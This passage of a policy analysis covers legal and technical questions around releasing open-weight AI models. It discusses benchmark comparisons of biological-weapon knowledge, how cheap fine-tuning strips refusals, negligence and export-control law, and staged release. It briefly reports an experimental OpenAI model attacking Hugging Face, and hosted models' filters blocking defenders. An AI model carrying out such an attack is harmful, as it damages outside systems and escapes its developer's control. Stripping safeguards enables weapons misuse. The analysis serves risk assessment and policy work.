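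Wallace and colleagues warn of this, and recommend that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's High threshold is meant to reflect absolute risk, since it does not rise when a rival publishes a better model. But OpenAI has not published the scores it uses for the threshold, so outsiders cannot check that they stay fixed.

Two models with the same scores may also carry different risks. One may make fewer things up, cost less to run or be easier to fine-tune.

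### Open-weight releases in 2026

Casper and colleagues surveyed models released up to October 2025 and found a published test of this kind only for gpt-oss. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a later release decision in which marginal risk played a larger part.

Beam, Reflection AI's first open-weight model, has 501 billion weights. The company rated the model's biological and chemical weapons risk as "Limited". Under its framework, this means the model neither materially shifts the balance between attackers and defenders nor materially expands the threats compared with similar open-weight models. If open models improve steadily, each new one could meet the second condition.

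Reflection AI used four of SecureBio's knowledge tests to compare Beam with 12 other open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Glimmer. All figures are percentages, and the expert figures are approximate because experts often answered only questions in their own fields.

| Test | Experts | Beam | Highest of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33 | 48.5 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) |
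| Advanced biology problems | 14 | 37.9 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Virology, text questions only | 21.1 | 52 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) |
| Work with human pathogens | 31 | 61 | 61 (Beam) |

The last test covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. All 13 models beat the expert score, and Beam scored highest. Beam was still rated Limited because the top five models were within one point of each other. By the same reasoning, the next developer could publish a model that scores slightly higher than Beam.

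Beam did less well on two tests of longer, computer-based biology tasks, ranking eleventh on both. On a weapons-related chemistry test, it scored 62.4 per cent, compared with 78.2 per cent for the best model, GLM-5.3. All these tests are proxy benchmarks.

The company also measured how often each model refused high-risk biology requests. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1 per cent, Beam 64.6 per cent and gpt-oss-120b 61.3 per cent. None of the other ten models refused more than 35.9 per cent. With most of these models, a person who asks for dangerous help will often get an answer without removing any safeguard, although the test did not measure whether the answers were correct or useful.

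Reflection AI ran these tests on Beam with its refusals in place, and does not describe testing a version fine-tuned toward misuse in its account of the biological evaluations. The scores are therefore closer to a minimum for what an attacker could obtain, whereas OpenAI tried to estimate the maximum. They also don't show what the developers of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Muse Glimmer tested before release.

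Reflection AI went further than OpenAI's published gpt-oss tests in one respect, by studying how much people could do with the model. It recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave ten of them an early version of Beam and the other ten Kimi K3. Each had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus, which an expert then scored. Nobody did any laboratory work. Beam users averaged 0.4 points and Kimi K3 users 6.6. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi K3 users scored zero, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56.

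Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help, while acknowledging that the sample was small and the difference not statistically significant. The trial cannot support so firm a conclusion. It had no group working without AI, so it could compare the two models but not measure how much either helped. Ten people are also too few to rule out rare successes, which matter because the weapons risk comes from the few people who succeed. If one novice in ten could do as well with Beam as the best Kimi K3 user did, a group of ten would contain no such person about 35 per cent of the time. The best Kimi K3 user's score may reflect that person's own ability more than the model's help, but the trial cannot show which.

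Neither OpenAI nor Reflection AI reported that its model had crossed a biological danger threshold. Beam could still reach OpenAI's High level despite its Limited rating, because the High level depends on how much a model helps novices, not on what other models can do. It is also unclear whether Kimi K3, which outscored Beam on most of the tests, would reach that level. The government findings described earlier, AISI's on cyberattacks and CAISI's on jailbreaks, do not resolve this uncertainty.

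The best open-weight models of 2026 may be near or past OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025. If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by four to seven months, as they do on most other measures, they would have reached a similar level by early 2026, but this is only an inference.

Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High. If a modified version of a model did so, OpenAI's reasoning would no longer justify publishing that model. The researchers suggested that developers would then need ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks, along with wider investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats. They cited TAR as one way to prevent such fine-tuning, but it proved much easier to defeat in later tests than its developers had first claimed.

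## The same model under five legal standards

Suppose a large American company has trained two models and wants to publish the weights of both. Each model took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing power to train. The company earns and spends enough to fall into the top tier of every American text described above, and it has signed the EU Code of Practice. For both models, it sets the danger threshold at serious help for an untrained person in making a biological weapon.

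Model A stays below that threshold. The company's testers removed its refusals, trained it on the best specialist text they could get and connected it to search tools, and it still gave a novice little useful help. Model B refuses dangerous requests as released, but a copy retrained for a few hundred dollars crosses the threshold. A customer who compared only the released versions' refusal rates might think Model B was safer.

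Both models are hypothetical. Among published models, gpt-oss comes closest to Model A, according to OpenAI's report of its own tests. None of the developers discussed above has reported publishing a model like Model B.

### What the company may publish

The table assumes that no open-weight model already gives the same help as Model B.

| Standard | Model A | Model B | What the text leaves open |
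|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | May publish. Hostile fine-tuning tests are good evidence of reasonable care. | Probably a ban. Cheaply altered copies count against the company, which may not release a model at unreasonable risk. | How likely an attack must be before the risk is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 (since replaced) | May publish, with a safety protocol and detailed test records | Probably a ban, because the company may not deploy at unreasonable risk | Whether an attack is a "probable consequence" of publishing |
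| EU Code of Practice | May publish, even with weak refusals, normally after outside evaluation | A ban for signatories. Refusals that strangers can cheaply remove are not "sufficiently robust" for a model this dangerous. | Whether the AI Office accepts the danger tiers that each company sets |
| Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois | May publish, with a framework and a truthful report | May also publish, unless the company's own framework rules it out | Whether victims of an attack could win a negligence suit |
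| FRONTIER Act (in committee) | May publish, with a report | No automatic ban. An assessor weighs benefits against risk, and the commerce secretary can block a release that presents an imminent risk. | How assessors estimate benefit and risk, and how officials interpret "imminent" |

SB 1047, the original RAISE Act and the EU Code would all probably prevent the publication of Model B, but only the Code applies today. Frontier AI laws would still allow an American company that stayed out of the European market to publish the model if the company's own framework permitted it.

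The company would have had its best argument under the original RAISE Act. It could have argued that an attack by someone who retrained Model B was not a probable consequence of publishing it. This argument is risky because, if courts accepted it for every rare catastrophe, the duty would hardly ever apply to the events that legislators had in mind.

The two models are harder to tell apart than they look in the table. Passing a test shows only that the testers failed to make the model dangerous with the methods they had. If someone finds better methods a year later, or connects the weights to better tools, a Model A may turn out to be a Model B. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would give an assessor seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, but that would be too late for weights the company had already published.

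Model B's legal position also changes if a rival's open-weight model already gives the same help. Under the EU Code or a duty of care, the company could argue that releasing Model B adds little risk. The exclusions for public information in SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act would not help it, however.

### Reasonable care as a calculation

American negligence law has a well-known formula for how much care is enough. In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man responsible for watching it was ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if:

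B < P × L

The court found the barge's owner partly at fault because it was fair to expect someone aboard during working hours in such a busy harbour.

The figures in this example for Model B are invented. A biological attack would cause $100 billion in losses. Publishing the weights, instead of serving the model through an API, adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of an attack. Keeping the weights private would cost the company and the public $300 million in lost benefits. P × L is then $100 million, which is less than the $300 million burden, so publishing is not careless. If the added chance were 1 in 100, P × L would be $1 billion, and reasonable care would require the company to keep the weights private.

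With these figures, the answer changes when release adds 3 in 1,000 to the chance of an attack. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to say whether a real model is above or below the threshold. A duty of care might therefore forbid the release of Model B, and the company couldn't tell in advance. Model A is a much easier case. If publishing it adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of an attack, P × L is only $1 million, and the company's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 without changing the answer.

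Under the formula, reasonable care can also require safeguards that don't fully work. Suppose that filtering Model B's training data would cost $2 million and halve the added chance of 1 in 1,000. Filtering would reduce expected losses by $50 million, so leaving it out would be careless, even though a determined attacker could put the knowledge back. Reasonable care would not require a tamper-resistance method that cost the same but that attackers could defeat in an afternoon, because it would barely reduce expected losses.

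The company cannot defend itself merely by proving that no safeguard lasts, because keeping the weights private is also a precaution and is always available. The court would have to decide whether the benefits of publishing them were worth the risk. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, counts the social value of an activity as well as the profit from it. This helps publishers of weights, because much of the benefit of publishing goes to other people.

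Common practice would not protect the company either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners responsible for losses in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios to receive the forecast, even though owners did not yet generally supply them. By the same reasoning, a developer that skips malicious fine-tuning tests cannot excuse itself on the grounds that most of its rivals skip them.

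The formula has a serious weakness when the harm is catastrophic, because it relies on the careless party to pay. A company worth $10 billion cannot pay for $100 billion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be cautious. This is an argument for rules that apply before release.

### When infeasibility is no excuse

Some laws deliberately require what industry cannot yet do. Under the Clean Air Act, Missouri limited sulphur dioxide from power plants. Union Electric, which ran three of them around St. Louis, argued that it could not meet the limits with existing technology at a bearable cost. In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not reject a state's plan for that reason, because Congress had meant to force companies to develop controls that then looked infeasible. The Court added that, in a literal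 sense, no such plan is infeasible, since a plant that cannot comply can always shut down.

Under the ruling, a company could still seek relief by asking the state for an exception or by raising the difficulty of complying when the agency set a timetable. Two justices agreed with the decision but doubted that Congress would have wanted a city to lose its electricity.

A technology-forcing rule for AI would make the company keep Model B's weights private until someone invented a good enough safeguard. Such a rule can only work before release, because the company cannot add a new safeguard to copies that other people hold the way a utility can fit new equipment to a power plant that is already running.

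Whether the rule would force any useful invention depends on what it requires. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, no developer could comply with a requirement that refusals be impossible to remove, and research spending on it would be wasted. But developers could work towards a requirement that the model stay below a danger threshold after a specified attack, by filtering data more thoroughly or making safeguards harder to remove. That requirement would also need a measurable target, as the limits on sulphur dioxide had, and none of the AI texts contains one.

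SB 1047's duty of reasonable care follows the weighing test in *Carroll Towing*. Its ban on releases at unreasonable risk, like the ban in the original RAISE Act, also involves weighing, but it applies even to a developer whose best safeguards leave the risk unreasonable. The spring draft of SB 1047, which aimed for safeguards that users could not remove, was much closer to *Union Electric*. The EU Code is too, because it does not lower its standard when the standard is hard to meet. But the Code lets companies propose their own danger tiers, and the Missouri utility in *Union Electric* had no similar freedom.

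The FRONTIER Act mixes the two approaches. Its assessors would weigh benefits against risks, but for the model as a whole rather than for a single precaution. Its emergency orders are closer to *Union Electric*, because the secretary could issue one even if the developer had no way to correct the problem. The enacted disclosure laws follow neither case. Under those laws, whether a safeguard works matters mainly because the company must not mislead the public about it.

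### Whether a ban on Model B would be justified

Zvi Mowshowitz, who defended SB 1047, thinks developers should keep a model like B private until someone solves the problem. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, takes a similar position in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. It wants release standards where "openness is granted in proportion to demonstrated safety". Weak models would face few restrictions, and developers would need progressively better evidence of safety to release stronger ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also rejects a simple choice between open and closed models.

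The think tank makes its case partly to protect open models. It fears that one serious misuse could lead governments to restrict all of them, much as accidents turned the public against nuclear power. It also observes that developers share no standard for when to publish a model, so one company may withhold a model as too dangerous while another releases one that is at least as dangerous.

The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions currently threaten innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security. It also argues that Hillary Clinton and others are wrong to consider open models more dangerous than equally powerful closed ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, suggested in August 2025 that the United States opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance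 Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* makes a fuller case, aimed mainly at proposals to ban Chinese models. It argues that regulators should focus on "conduct, not code". It cites a July 2026 letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other companies said that open weights strengthen competition and may be one of the most important routes to safety. In another letter that month, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies cited a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products.

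These benefits are real, but most come from open models in general. A start-up that wants to adapt a model to its own data can usually do so with Model A. The survey does not show how many founders need a model that could help a novice make a weapon. The objection would be much stronger if every frontier model crossed the threshold. Open models would then stay at a fixed level while closed ones kept improving, and a rule meant for rare cases would give a few companies a lasting advantage.

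The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by an experimental OpenAI model is the best example of a security benefit of open weights. According to the Atlantic Council, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack, but the hosted models blocked the work, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems. A closed model's filters can stop defenders as well as attackers. A provider could partly solve this by restricting verified defenders less, but they would still depend on the provider's permission in an emergency.

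The law usually deals with general-purpose tools by punishing people who misuse them, which works well when the threat of punishment deters people and compensation can repair the damage. The threat would not deter someone willing to start an epidemic, and compensation could not repair the damage. Most legal systems restrict explosives for similar reasons, even though many buyers have legitimate uses for them, but leave chainsaws on open sale. If the test result is right, Model B is more like explosives than chainsaws.

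Critics can fairly call this result uncertain. The tests measure knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting or written plans, and none of the studies described earlier shows that an open-weight model has helped anyone make a biological weapon. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) reports that the NTIA, a U.S. government agency that advises on technology policy, concluded in July 2024 that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time". The agency looked at marginal risk and recommended continued monitoring for unacceptable risks. Its conclusion was about the evidence in 2024 and would not settle the case of a model that had failed a good test.

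Foreign releases raise the hardest objection to an American ban. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the model was within one generation of the American frontier on independent measures. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier in May. In July, CAISI judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American one released about six months earlier. If a foreign laboratory will soon publish something equivalent to Model B, an American ban would delay access to that capability by only months.

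Those months help more against some threats than others. Software companies can find and fix many flaws in half a year, but developing vaccines or improving surveillance for new diseases often takes longer. The EU's rules also cover Chinese companies that supply models in the EU, but a European order would not stop an AI laboratory from publishing weights elsewhere.

The case for stopping Model B is nevertheless strong while nobody else has published anything equally dangerous. A company that waits can still publish later if better tests or safeguards appear, but it cannot undo publication. Once equivalent help is freely available, withholding Model B protects far fewer people, and the loss of competition and research is harder to defend. A justified ban would therefore need to cover a specific danger, rely on a test that outsiders can check, and end when the facts change. SB 1047 and the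 original RAISE Act might have rightly stopped Model B, but their vague standards could also have deterred a cautious company from publishing Model A.

### Staged access before release

The company can take some precautions with either model before anyone downloads it, such as giving a limited group access first. Casper and colleagues see this staged access as a chance to watch for unexpected uses and change the safeguards or the release plan in time. It would be most useful if the company did not know whether it had a Model A or a Model B, because it could let outside specialists fine-tune the model under supervision. If the company knew it had a Model B, staging would only postpone the decision.

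The FRONTIER Act would make staged release easier. Giving people access to a model mainly so they can evaluate it would not count as deployment. A company that deployed a model confidentially for security reasons could delay its public report, as long as it sent the report to the under secretary by the time that deployment began. Officials could then read the risk assessment before the public could download the weights.

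But the bill would not require any company to release models in stages. Legislators could add a fixed waiting period, perhaps 60 days of supervised testing for any model above a certain capability level. Every publisher of weights could comply with that duty, however well or poorly its models resist tampering.

Companies have already used staged release at the government's request. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a developer that first released its models to a "small group of trusted partners" whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The developer called this a short-term step while it worked with officials on a process it could repeat for later releases.

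For models above a danger threshold, the Centre for Future Generations suggests letting only verified researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank controls access to health data. Researchers could also experiment with a model in a sandbox without obtaining its weights. The sandbox is the better choice for Model B because, if hundreds of researchers held copies of the weights, a single leak would have the same effect as publication.

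### Duties for websites and cloud services

After release, the law can still apply to websites that distribute weights and cloud services that run open models for customers. A law could require a website to remove altered copies that give serious help with weapons, and to check who downloads the most capable models. This would make dangerous copies harder to find. But the Centre for Future Generations notes that copies also spread through mirror sites, torrents and peer-to-peer networks, whose users could ignore such a duty.

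A website operator would also struggle to recognise a copy that someone had renamed or merged with another model. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Lawmakers would need to settle the same questions for any duty on hosts.

Cloud services are a more promising target. The largest open-weight models need hardware that few individuals own, so many people pay a company to run them. That company can screen requests and check its customers, as the developer of a closed model does. The company has less control over customers who rent only the hardware and run the model themselves, and none over people who run smaller models at home.

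The FRONTIER Act would probably leave states free to impose such duties. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, it preserves state rules on AI deployment and use, and the bill's definition of a developer excludes a company that only deploys a model. A state could therefore require a cloud service to screen requests for weapons help, even if it could no longer require the original developer to undergo an audit.

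Governments could also control the data needed to modify a model. The Centre for Future Generations points out that specialised datasets are often harder to obtain than the models themselves. Such controls could protect a filtered language model. They could not protect Model B, which already contains the knowledge, or protein models, because the data they lack is mostly public.

### Joe Khawam's case for export controls at chokepoints

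Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology to foreigners. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that applied these controls to model weights, but only those of closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The rule excluded open-weight models because nobody can contain weights after publication, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. *The Open Weight Paradox* reports that the department told its officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule.

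The department used export controls on AI models again on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the National Law Review, the department exempted some trusted partners two weeks later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. Mayer Brown reports that the department relied partly on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

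That order could take effect because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work, though only at the right chokepoints. Khawam is a former State Department lawyer who advised on export controls, according to his Just Security profile.

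Model B is easiest to control just before the company publishes its weights. If the company needed a licence to give the weights to any foreign person, it could not put them on a public website, because it could not check who downloaded them. An order requiring this licence would in effect ban public release, without any new safety law.

The company could also challenge it in court. American export rules generally exempt technology that is already public, and the company could dispute whether officials may use those rules to prevent publication. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a licence requirement for publishing encryption code. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the requirement violated free speech, but the court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing and the government relaxed its rules, so the question remained unsettled. Courts might give model weights less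 protection than code because people cannot read weights the way they read code.

After publication, export controls can still limit access to advanced chips and rented computing power. These limits would do little to stop people from modifying Model B, since retraining it costs only a few hundred dollars, but they could make it harder for foreign groups to run the largest models at scale or train new ones. According to an article in Just Security, controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when developers around the world share and adapt open weights.

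The FRONTIER Act could also prevent officials from using export controls in response to imminent catastrophic risk, since they would have to use the bill's own emergency procedure. The commerce secretary could still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a foreign military, but the stated reason would matter a great deal in court.

China may itself restrict some releases. In July 2026, Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was considering export restrictions on AI, including open-weight models. Shivam describes the draft rules that followed in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. They could require approval to export certain models, with thresholds that include 10^26 training operations, two trillion weights or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The restrictions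 would not cover access through an API.

If China adopted these rules and applied them to published weights, fewer foreign models would be available to replace Model B, and an American or European ban would achieve more. But the reported thresholds are based on a model's size and rank rather than its danger, so a very large Model A could need approval while a smaller Model B might not.
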